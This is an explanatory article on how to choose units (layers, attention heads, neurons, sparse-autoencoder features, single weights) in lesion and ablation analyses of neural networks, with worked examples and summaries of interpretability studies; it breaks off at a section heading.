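# Choosing the units in lesion analyses of neural networks

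## What a lesion analysis measures and what it can remove

A lesion analysis disables part of a trained neural network, without retraining the rest, and measures how the network's performance changes. Machine-learning researchers usually call this ablation, but they also use that word for rebuilding a system from scratch without one of its ingredients. Rebuilding tests the system's design, while a lesion analysis examines what the parts of one trained network do.

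A unit is whatever the analyst disables and scores as one piece. It may be as small as a single number inside the network or as large as a whole layer. Granularity is how finely the analyst divides the network into units. Observing the units' activity is not enough to rank them. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) explains that a unit's activity reflects only what reaches it, so a researcher has to disturb the unit to learn what it does to the output.

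### The parts of a network

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network on handwritten digits. Its input is 784 numbers, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image. Its neurons are arranged in successive stages, called layers. The first layer has 20 neurons, the second has 10, and the last has 10 outputs, one for each digit. The largest output is the network's answer. Each of the 30 neurons in the first two layers multiplies every number it receives by a weight, the counterpart of a synapse, and adds up the products. It passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. In many networks a neuron also adds a constant, called a bias, to its sum, but Meyes and colleagues left biases out.

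This network has two parts to lesion if the unit is a hidden layer, 30 if it is a hidden neuron, and 15,980 if it is a weight. Deleting one neuron from the first hidden layer removes 794 weights at once, 784 incoming and 10 outgoing.

Larger networks have further parts. Many image networks use filters: a filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the whole image, so that one filter yields a map of where some pattern occurs. Language models mostly have a different design, the transformer. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token the network keeps a long list of numbers that the layers modify in turn. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the now common view of this list as a residual stream, a shared channel from which every component takes its input and to which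 it adds its output. Leaving out some details, one layer does this to the stream $x$:

$$x' = x + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

An attention head carries information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much each earlier token should count and adds the corresponding mixture of their contents to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each token separately and is built much like the digit network. One matrix of weights feeds a row of neurons, and a second matrix carries their outputs back to the stream. In a language model, "neuron" normally means a neuron in an MLP block. Some transformers have several MLP blocks, called experts, side by side in a layer, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them.

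Because every component's output goes into the same stream, any component can affect any later one. An edge is the whole flow of information from one component to another, and it usually runs through many weights. Replacing a component's output changes what all later components receive, while replacing it on one edge changes what only one of them receives. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls the single-edge replacement more surgical.

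The units discussed so far are parts of the architecture. An analyst can also lesion a feature direction, a weighted combination of neuron activations that represents one property of the input, but someone has to find that direction first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes neurons and heads as coordinates of the architecture and features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses.

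### The four choices

Four choices determine what a lesion analysis measures: the unit, the method of disabling it, the task and its score, and the comparison with the intact network. Each involves further choices, so analyses can differ in many ways. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies of transformers and found that no two used the same procedure.

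The unit in a lesion analysis can be a component or a set of weights. A structural lesion silences the output of a whole component, such as a neuron, a head or a layer. A parameter-level lesion changes one or more weights and leaves the components in place. Changing weights can also silence a whole component. For example, Meyes and colleagues silenced a neuron by setting all its incoming weights to zero. The network had no biases, so the neuron then output zero on every image.

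When the analyst silences an output, something has to stand in its place. Four replacement values are in common use:

- Zero: the unit outputs 0 on every input.
- Mean: the unit outputs its average over a chosen set of inputs.
- Resample: the unit outputs what it produced on some other input. This is also called activation patching.
- Noise: the unit outputs what it produces after the analyst has added random noise to the numbers that encode the input.

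A neuron in the digit network outputs zero whenever its sum is not positive, so zero is an ordinary value for it. Zero is not an ordinary output for an attention head, and setting heads to zero can push a transformer into states that it never reaches in normal use. Mean and resample values keep the transformer closer to its normal states, but they also remove less, because whatever stays constant across the chosen inputs survives the lesion. The size of the measured loss can therefore depend on which replacement value is used.

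Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that an analyst can control which parts of a model a lesion disturbs by choosing the replacement value. If the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", a value from "The Louvre is in" disturbs the parts that identify the landmark. A value from an Italian version of the sentence disturbs the parts that process the language of the text, and may leave recall of the fact intact. With text, the analyst must also choose which tokens to lesion. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) sets its chosen neurons to zero at every token except the first, where attention heads tend to place surplus attention.

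In the digit network, a neuron's apparent role depends on how performance is scored. Silencing neuron 19 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 percentage points, and accuracy fell far more on the digit 1 than on any other digit. Silencing neuron 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points, so an analyst who scored only the fives would have called neuron 3 a hindrance. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) addresses this by measuring both the drop in overall accuracy and the spread of the drops across classes for each lesioned group of neurons.

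The last step is to compare the lesioned network's performance with a baseline. The intact digit network classified 94.64% of the test images correctly. Removing neuron 12 lowered that by 44.5 points and removing neuron 6 lowered it by 1.4, so the two are easy to tell apart. The comparison is harder when the analyst removes many units together, because a network with less capacity does worse whatever the missing units did. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore compares each lesion with one of the same size that removes randomly chosen units of the same types.

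When the score is noisy, each lesion also needs to be tested repeatedly. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, lesioned a network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders, where the score varies from game to game. Each damaged version played 16 games per trial for 512 trials. The intact network averaged 337 points and random moves averaged 148, which gave them both an upper and a lower reference point.

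### Necessary, sufficient, or a share

Researchers use lesions to support three claims about a unit, and evidence for one is not always evidence for another. A unit is necessary if the network fails at the task without it. It is sufficient if the network still succeeds when all the other units are removed. Its contribution is the amount of the measured performance attributed to it. Suppose a task depends on two neurons, A and B, and the network scores 90 when intact and 10 by guessing. The table gives the scores for two ways the neurons might work together.

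| Neurons left working | Either one is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90 | 90 |
| A only | 90 | 10 |
| B only | 90 | 10 |
| Neither | 10 | 10 |

If either neuron is enough on its own, removing A alone does not reduce performance. A is then sufficient but not necessary, and an analyst who removes only one unit at a time would report that neither neuron matters. If both neurons are needed, removing A reduces performance by 80 points, because A is necessary but not sufficient.

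One way to measure a unit's share is its Shapley value, which is its average effect on performance over every possible order of adding the units. In both columns, A adds 80 points in one of the two orders and nothing in the other, so its share is 40, and so is B's. A unit can therefore have the same share whether or not it is necessary.

Such arrangements occur in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda, who use the same two logical patterns, point to backup heads, which are attention heads that take over part of another head's function when that head is disabled. Their test of sufficiency is also milder than removing everything else. They run the model on an altered input, restore one component's output to what it was on the original input, and check whether the original answer returns. If it does, the component carries enough information to produce the answer. But the restored output already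 includes whatever earlier components computed from the original input, so the test doesn't show whether the component could have computed that information by itself. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives, for an idealised model, that the quantity determining whether restoring a part is enough is generally unrelated to the quantity determining whether removing it does harm, and that neither limits the other without further assumptions.

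Neuroscientists have had the same trouble with the words "necessary" and "sufficient". *Lost in translation* argues that they suit simple chains of causes but fit badly where many factors act jointly. In those cases, each factor is typically an insufficient but necessary part of a set that is itself sufficient but unnecessary, because other sets would also have produced the effect.

Dividing the network's score into a share for each unit works better when units act jointly. Fakhar and Hilgetag use Shapley values, which add up to the intact network's score, so a unit with a value of 80 in their game-playing network accounts for a little under a quarter of the 337 points. They warn that this value does not show what the unit computes.

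### From damaged brains to damaged networks

Lesion analysis began with the study of brains. In 1861 Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had lost almost all speech and found damage in the left frontal lobe. Physicians similarly linked other abilities to other parts of the brain. In the 1920s Karl Lashley tested the approach experimentally by removing pieces of cortex from rats that had learned to run mazes. How much of this ability the rats lost depended more on how much tissue he removed than on where he removed it. The central question for lesion studies since then has been whether a function is located in one part of a system or spread throughout it.

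Lesion analysis carried over to connectionism, which modelled the mind with small artificial networks. Millière and Buckner (2024) recount in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that early researchers mostly disabled nodes at random and found that performance declined gradually, as it often does in damaged brains. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged a network that mapped written words to meanings, and it made the mixture of visual and semantic errors known from patients with deep dyslexia, largely regardless of where the damage was. Researchers now usually make targeted lesions, disabling a part because they suspect it does a particular job. Millière and Buckner note that the results are harder to interpret than the old picture of localized functions would suggest, because a network may spread one concept over many neurons and use each neuron for several concepts.

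Artificial networks remove the practical obstacles. The experimenter has access to every connection and to the activity of every unit on any input, and can make lesions as precise as needed (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*). According to *Connectomes*, altering individual synapses at scale in living brains is still an aspiration. A lesion in software is also reversible, so the analyst can restore the network and try the next combination. The only limit is the number of combinations. The digit network's 30 hidden neurons can be lesioned in about a billion ways. Fakhar and Hilgetag's network, with 19 neurons and 51 connections, has too many combinations of connections to try them all, so they tested a sample.

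But complete access does not guarantee a useful answer. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording disabled each transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and recorded which games would no longer start. Some transistors mattered for one game but not for others. Jonas and Kording called this result "grossly misleading" because a transistor performs a simple operation that is not specific to any game.

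### The problem of granularity

An analysis can identify different parts of the same network as important for the same task, depending on the granularity of the units. Li and Subramani compared granularities in five language models on six tasks, including addition and school science questions. For each of 1,000 inputs per task, they ranked the units by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. They defined the task's circuit as the units kept for at least half of the inputs, and lesioned it by setting its outputs to zero.

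When the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 per model), a typical input shared 88.6% of its selected units with the task's circuit. But these units served nearly every task, and lesioning a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than lesioning other tasks' circuits. When the units were single neurons (more than 229,000 per model), the extra accuracy loss from lesioning the task's own circuit rose to 29.4 points. The selected neurons were therefore more specialised, but most of them changed from one input to the next, and the share in common with the task's circuit fell to 3.9%. A second ranking method gave the same contrast, although it picked largely different units.

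The conflict can be sharper, as in the game-playing network, where removing one neuron did no harm but removing one of its connections did. Some scores avoid this disagreement by design. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) defines contributions so that a coarse part's score is exactly the sum of the scores of its finer parts. Lesion scores need not add up this way, and even when they do, an analyst still has to determine at which level to describe the network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) observed that researchers know a network's causal structure with certainty, down to the single parameter, but still lack the correct unit of analysis. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the choice of unit as a critical question for the field and warns that a wrong assumption about it will doom the analysis.

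## Choosing among layers, attention heads, neurons and learned features

Choosing a unit is easier once the analyst has written down the claim that the lesions should support. If the claim is that a language model recalls facts in the MLP blocks of its middle layers, whole MLP blocks are a suitable unit, because the claim does not depend on how any block works inside. A claim that one attention head copies a person's name to the end of a sentence calls for lesioning only that head's output at the last token. A classifier that is claimed to rely on gender when it predicts someone's job may have no component that corresponds to gender, in which case the analyst has to look for a direction in its activations that represents gender.

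Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, survey the units researchers have used and tie the choice to the goal. Layers, heads or neurons may be enough for finding where in a network something happens. An analyst who already has a hypothesis about an intermediate variable can search for a subspace (a set of directions) that behaves as the hypothesis predicts. An analyst without a hypothesis does better to start with many fine-grained learned directions. Knowing the location has limited uses, though. The survey cites a finding by Hase and others that the locations that causal tests identify are not the best places to edit a model.

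Mueller and colleagues compare units on four properties:

- Granularity: how small a piece of the computation one unit covers.
- Number: how many units the analyst has to search through.
- Bottleneck: whether all the relevant information has to pass through the unit.
- Origin: whether the unit is native to the model or someone has to learn it on top of the model.

If a unit is a bottleneck, meaning that all the information passes through it, a lesion that leaves the score unchanged shows that the task did not need what the lesion removed. Otherwise, the score may be unchanged only because the information had another route through the network.

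### A unit too fine for the claim

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran the transistor experiment mentioned earlier on a processor that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari game console. It has 3,510 transistors of the kind they tested. They forced these permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the processor still drew the first frame of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

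Of these lesions, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped exactly one, and 1,565 had no effect. (The published counts add up to one too many.) A lesion that stops only Donkey Kong shows that the game does not start when that transistor is stuck on, but not what the transistor is for or that it specialises in Donkey Kong. A transistor is part of something like an adder, which any program can use, and several levels of organisation (logic gates, adders, registers and instructions) lie between it and a game. Whether a game starts without the transistor depends on which operations the game needs in its first moments.

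Jonas and Kording attribute the limits of their lesion results to the task as well as the unit. They argue that the same lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. A fine-grained unit therefore requires an equally narrow task. They also doubt that coarser lesions would have been enough to explain the processor. Disabling the whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they do not regard knowing a function's location as understanding it.

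*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) gives an example with a coarse unit. In this parable, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged with a hammer and finds that those with no picture all have damage to the video card. She correctly concludes that the display needs the video card, and the whole card is a suitable unit for that claim. The finding doesn't explain how the card produces a picture.

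### Layers, heads, experts and filters

Silencing a layer of a transformer usually means leaving out what the layer adds to the residual stream, which still carries the output of the earlier layers forward at every token. Setting the stream itself to zero at the same depth is a far larger lesion, because it also deletes everything the earlier layers added. Information from the earlier layers has to pass through the stream at one token or another, but it can bypass a single layer's addition. The digit network of Meyes and colleagues has no such bypass, so silencing either of its hidden layers sets all ten outputs to zero. This result shows only that information from the image must pass through that layer to reach the outputs.

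Layers are a convenient place to start because there are few of them. But each layer has many functions, and Mueller and colleagues point out that interventions on whole layers often have side effects beyond the function under study. If performance drops sharply, the analyst cannot tell whether the layer performed that function or whether later layers failed because so much was missing from the residual stream. Lesioning the attention block and the MLP block separately narrows this down a little, since only the attention block moves information between tokens.

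The choice of tokens can matter as much as the choice of component. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", silencing an MLP block only at the tokens of "Colosseum" tests whether the block helps to look up the landmark, while silencing it only at the last token tests whether it helps to produce the answer. Silencing it at every token combines the two effects. Some researchers therefore count one component at two tokens as two units, which multiplies the number of lesions by the number of tokens in the prompt.

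An attention head is the natural unit for claims about how information moves between tokens. In GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, each head produces 64 numbers per token, which a matrix converts into an addition to the residual stream. Lesioning a head replaces that addition and leaves the other heads in the layer unchanged. Mueller and colleagues list heads that specialise in syntax, in coreference (which words refer to the same thing) and in long-range dependencies. They also warn that heads almost always have several functions, since 64 numbers can carry several kinds of information. An analyst who finds that a lesion does harm therefore still has to find out which function mattered. A lesion may also do no harm because a backup head has taken over.

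In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert processes only the tokens that the router sends to it, so lesioning it leaves all other tokens untouched in that layer. The analyst can set the expert's output to zero, which removes its share of the block's output, or bar the router from choosing it, which sends its tokens to other experts and tests whether they can replace it. In a layer with 64 equally busy experts and two experts per token, each expert handles about 3% of the tokens. An expert may therefore be essential for those tokens but barely affect the overall score, so the analyst should score the affected tokens separately.

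Silencing a convolutional filter normally means setting its whole map to zero, which suits claims about a pattern wherever it occurs in the image. To test whether a network recognises cars by the wheels at the bottom of the picture, the analyst can set only the bottom of the map to zero. Many image networks rescale each map right after the filter, subtracting a stored mean and adding a learned constant. Setting the filter's weights to zero then usually leaves a map with a constant value other than zero, so the analyst has to silence the map after the rescaling. Like a neuron, a filter may respond to several unrelated patterns.

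### Why a neuron may be the wrong cut

For each token, an MLP block adds up one vector per neuron:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = b + \sum_i h_i(x)\, w_i$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the activity of neuron $i$, a single number, and $w_i$ is the fixed list of weights that carries this activity back to the stream. Setting the neuron to zero at a token removes $h_i(x)\,w_i$ and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged. The analyst can list all the neurons and lesion each in turn without training anything. Lesioning single neurons sometimes gives a clear answer. Mueller and colleagues describe how Bau and others found neurons in an image generator that produced trees or windows, and confirmed their role by switching them off and on.

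Most neurons are harder to describe. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents many more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction that runs across several neurons. Each neuron then helps represent several properties. This works as long as few properties are present at once.

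An example shows how this affects a lesion. Suppose a network represents properties A, B and C with two neurons, using directions 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). Later layers measure a property's strength by multiplying each neuron's activity by the corresponding number in the property's direction and adding the products. When a property occurs alone, its strength is 1 in the intact network. The table gives this strength for each property after four lesions.

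| Lesion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 set to zero | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Neuron 2 set to zero | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All activity along B's direction removed | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Only B's own share of the activity removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Silencing neuron 1 deletes A but also weakens B and C, so an analyst who tested only a task about A would call it the A neuron. Silencing neuron 2 leaves B and C with identical activity, so the network can no longer tell them apart. No neuron lesion removes B alone. Removing all activity along B's direction removes B but also damages A and C, because their directions are not at right angles to B's. Removing B without affecting A and C, as in the last row, requires knowing how much of the activity belongs to B.

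An analyst who has labelled examples of B can look for its direction by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations. Mueller and colleagues warn that probes often find information that the model contains but does not use. Lesioning the direction is one way to check whether the model uses it. Probes also find only the properties that someone thought to label.

### What sparse autoencoders buy and cost

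A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that looks for directions without labels. Researchers train it on the activations from one place in the model. It converts each activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $f_i(x)$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from one direction $v_i$ per feature:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

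The last term is the reconstruction error, the part of $x$ that the features do not account for. Training minimises the squared size of this error plus a penalty for using many features at once. Setting feature $j$ to zero changes $x$ to $x - f_j(x)\,v_j$. This has the same form as the neuron lesion, but the directions come from the SAE's training rather than the model's own weights.

Single features are often easier to interpret than single neurons, and the analyst can remove one without knowing beforehand what to look for. The first drawback is the error term $\varepsilon(x)$, which holds whatever the SAE failed to capture. If the analyst keeps this term in place, the lesion removes only the feature, but no feature lesion can remove anything in the error term. If the later layers receive only the rebuilt vector, the analyst has lesioned the error too, so the fair baseline is the model running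 on rebuilt vectors with all features active.

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, which is the SAE's full list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Adding some features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Other features in the larger dictionary overlapped with several features in the smaller one and seemed to combine them. When the researchers trained another SAE on the feature directions, a feature for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

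Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, for three colours and three shapes, while a larger one has nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. The larger dictionary is sparser because it describes a blue square with one active feature instead of two. Lesioning a single feature in the small dictionary removes blue from every shape. To test the effect of removing blue with the larger dictionary, the analyst has to lesion three features together, because lesioning "blue square" alone leaves blue circles and blue triangles intact. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

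*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs with random baselines and cites work showing that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy in SAE features, so a feature with a convincing label may still have the defects that SAEs were meant to remove.

Some properties need more than one direction to represent. Mueller and colleagues cite Engels and others, who found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Removing one direction flattens the circle onto a line and brings days from opposite sides together. A lesion has to remove both dimensions to erase the day of the week.

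### A feature-level lesion study and its successor

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, ran an early lesion study with SAE features. They trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, each with 64 times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions. The SAEs left 1–15% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The main task was subject-verb agreement. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do".

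They estimated the effect of every feature, kept those above a threshold as the circuit $C$, and set everything else to its average. They then measured how much of the performance remained:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for one verb form over the other, $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything set to its average. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half of it. In the reverse test, lesioning a few nodes of the feature circuit removed the ability, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be lesioned to produce the same effect.

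This comparison favours the features somewhat. An error term counts as one node but contains a whole vector, and Marks and colleagues say it is not fairly comparable to a neuron. When they removed the error terms in the residual stream, performance fell severely. They also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onward, because the earliest layers mostly handle specific words, which differ between the sentences used to find the circuit and those used to test it.

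Their second experiment matches the claim about gender at the start of this section. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier predicted profession with 61.9% accuracy and matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. The researchers inspected all 67 features in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. In the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession, accuracy rose from 24.4% to 76.0%.

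They could not repeat this with neurons, because almost none of the neurons had a recognisable meaning. Instead, they used labels from the balanced set to select the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. Lesioning those neurons raised accuracy on profession only to 75.5% and left the match with gender at 73.2%. These results were worse than those from the human judges' selections, even though the judges never saw the labels.

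However, "neuron" has two meanings in this literature. Marks and colleagues use it for any number in an activation vector, including those in an MLP block's output, where the weights $w_i$ have already mixed the hidden neurons together. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, and compared both kinds. Circuits made of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output numbers. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the network applies its nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately, which gives individual hidden neurons a special status that the output numbers lack.

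With the usual method of estimating effects, SAE features still gave slightly smaller circuits than hidden neurons. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues used a different method, which replaces the nonlinear steps with linear approximations while tracing effects backwards. About 200 hidden neurons then reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly. Arora and colleagues also asked the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found that rescaling one neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

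This makes the case for features much weaker on the agreement task, but it does not resolve the biography experiment, where features did better because people could recognise what they represented. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. For the Dallas question, they obtained 257 high-scoring neurons and selected 23 by hand because their descriptions were meaningful. An analyst who plans to lesion SAE features should therefore run the same test on hidden neurons first, and use features if the neurons give a larger circuit or one that nobody can interpret.

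Another approach is to change the model so that its native parts are easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, train transformers to have sparse circuits from the start. Mueller and colleagues expect that if features were aligned with neurons, each neuron could serve fewer features, so the model would have to be larger or perform worse. This approach also does not help an analyst who has to study an existing model.

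### The cost in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP block of 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. Lesioning the units one at a time takes one forward pass (one run of the model on one prompt) per unit per prompt. The table shows the total passes for 1,000 prompts and the time they take at 1,000 passes per second. Running the intact model on the same prompts adds 1,000 passes at each level.

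| Unit | Number | Forward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 12 | 12,000 | 12 seconds |
| Attention or MLP block | 24 | 24,000 | 24 seconds |
| Attention head | 144 | 144,000 | 2.4 minutes |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | 36.9 million | 10 hours |
| SAE feature (largest dictionary of Leask and colleagues, one layer) | 98,304 | 98.3 million | 27 hours |
| Single parameter | about 124 million | about 124 billion | 3.9 years |

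Testing each unit at one token at a time multiplies these totals by the number of tokens in the prompt. With prompts of 20 tokens, testing the heads takes 2.9 million passes and testing the neurons takes 737 million. There are also 679 million pairs of neurons, and lesioning each pair on every prompt would take more than 21 years at the same speed.

Testing SAE features takes fewer lesions than the table suggests if the replacement value is zero. Lesioning a feature that is already zero throughout a prompt changes nothing, so the analyst can skip it. If 50 features are active at each of 20 tokens, a prompt needs at most 1,000 lesions instead of 98,304. This shortcut does not work for GPT-2's neurons, because their activation function rarely outputs exactly zero.

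For neurons, a common solution is to estimate all the effects at once. Attribution patching computes how much the score would respond to a tiny change in each activation (the gradient) and multiplies this by the change the lesion would make. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many units there are. Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate for most SAE features and error terms but too low in the earliest layers, so they ran their experiments with a slower version that averages the gradient over ten steps. Because the scores are approximations, the analyst should confirm the highest-ranked units with real lesions. For the top 300 neurons, this takes 300,000 passes, or five minutes.

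Another way to save time is to lesion layers first and then examine neurons only in the layers that mattered. This can miss neurons whose effects cancel. If one neuron in a layer raises the score by 10 points, another lowers it by 10, and their effects add, silencing the whole layer leaves the score unchanged.

### What a lesion licenses

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer a general theory of what such experiments can show. They treat a network as a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. The variables are the network's activations. Setting an activation to zero or to its average replaces its mechanism with a constant, which they call a hard intervention. An explanation of the network is a second causal model with fewer variables, which correspond to groups of activations or to quantities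 computed from them. The explanation is faithful if interventions on its variables have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

In this theory, lesions are a special case in which the explanation is a very small model. Geiger and colleagues describe ablation as abstraction by a "three variable collider", in which the input and the condition of the unit (working or lesioned) both affect the output. A lesion therefore supports a claim about how the output depends on whether the unit is working, for the inputs and replacement value that the analyst used. It cannot confirm any particular account of what the unit represents, because the model has no variable for that.

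Suppose a network adds three numbers, and an analyst believes that a certain unit holds the sum of the first two. Setting the unit to zero makes the answers wrong, but this would also happen if the unit held only the first number. To distinguish these possibilities, the analyst can run the network on 1 + 2 + 3 while giving the unit the value it had on 4 + 5 + 6. If the unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, the answer should be 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds only the first number, the answer should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. Some lesions also replace a unit's value with one from another input, but here the analyst predicts the exact answer instead of only measuring how much performance drops.

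Real explanations rarely pass such tests on every input, so Geiger and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. How best to measure it depends on what the explanation is for. For safety, an explanation might have to be perfectly faithful on some kinds of input, while occasional failures on others are acceptable.

The theory also gives a condition for treating two things as separate units. Interventions on different units must have the same result in either order, and a later intervention on the same unit must override an earlier one. Neurons, attention heads and directions at right angles to one another meet this condition, but overlapping directions can fail it. In the example with two neurons, removing all activity along A's direction and then B's leaves different activity from removing B's first, so the score for lesioning both would depend on an arbitrary choice of order.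 Because heads, neurons and many sets of directions meet the condition, it does not determine which to use. Geiger and colleagues regard the usefulness of each division as an empirical hypothesis that experiments can refute.

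## Removing a neuron and removing its connections

Single weights also count as separate units under Geiger and colleagues' condition, because deleting two weights in either order leaves the same network. But deleting a weight changes a fixed part of the network, while silencing a neuron replaces a number that the network computes for each input. A neuron's score can therefore differ greatly from the scores for its connections.

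### One neuron, six lesions

Take a neuron with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose output $h$ feeds a later quantity $y$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 + 1), \qquad y = 3h$$

The digit network uses ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. This neuron has incoming weights of 2 and −1, a bias of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3. On the input (1, 1) the sum is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, so $h$ is 2 and $y$ is 3 × 2 = 6. The table gives the results of six lesions on the same input.

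| Lesion | $h$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Set $h$ to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Set $h$ to its average, here 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Set both incoming weights to zero, keep the bias | 1 | 3 |
| Set only the first weight to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Set only the second weight to zero | 3 | 9 |
| Set the outgoing weight to zero | 2 | 0 |

Removing both incoming weights cuts the neuron off from its inputs but does not silence it, because the bias still produces an output of 1. Meyes and colleagues could silence neurons this way only because their network had no biases. Removing the second weight raises $y$, because that weight was lowering the neuron's output. An analyst would correctly report that the neuron adds 6 to $y$ and that one of its connections subtracts 3.

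Removing the first weight happens to have the same effect here as silencing the neuron. The two lesions give different outputs on the input (1, 0), where $y$ is 9 in the intact network, 3 without the first weight and 0 without the neuron.

Now let $h$ feed a second target, $z = 2h$, which is 4 on the input (1, 1). Zeroing the weight from $h$ to $y$ reduces $y$ to 0 but leaves $z$ at 4. Silencing $h$ removes its effect on both targets. Deleting one of the weights into $h$ also affects both targets, because it changes $h$.

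Suppose the network's final answer is $2y - 3z$. The two routes then cancel exactly, so silencing $h$ leaves the answer at 0, but cutting only the connection to $y$ changes it to −12. This is one way removing a connection can do harm when removing the whole neuron does not, as happened in the network that plays Space Invaders.

### What each kind of lesion can reach

Lesioning a neuron is equivalent to lesioning a set of its weights. Setting all of its outgoing weights to zero has the same effect on later layers as setting its output to zero. Setting its incoming weights and bias to zero also works for a ReLU neuron but not for, say, a sigmoid neuron, which outputs 0.5 when its sum is zero. A mean lesion can also be made by changing weights and the bias. In the example, setting the incoming weights to zero and the bias to 1.5 holds $h$ at 1.5 on every input. A neuron in the digit network's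 first layer has 794 weights, and silencing it tests only one of the $2^{794}$ sets of those weights that an analyst could delete.

A weight lesion applies to every input and every token, so it cannot reproduce a neuron lesion made at only some tokens. An analyst can silence a neuron at the tokens of "Colosseum" and leave it working at the last token, but deleting one of the neuron's weights changes its computation at every token. The effect still varies with the input, and on (1, 0) deleting the second weight changes nothing because that weight multiplies a zero.

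Many networks also use the same weight in several places. A filter reuses its weights across an image, and a transformer reuses its weights across tokens. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla studied a digit recogniser in which 2,578 adjustable numbers controlled about 100,000 connections, or about 39 each on average. Deleting one of those numbers cuts every connection it controls. To cut a connection in only one place, the analyst has to replace the product of the weight and its input at that place, which is a lesion of an activation.

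### A weight is not an edge

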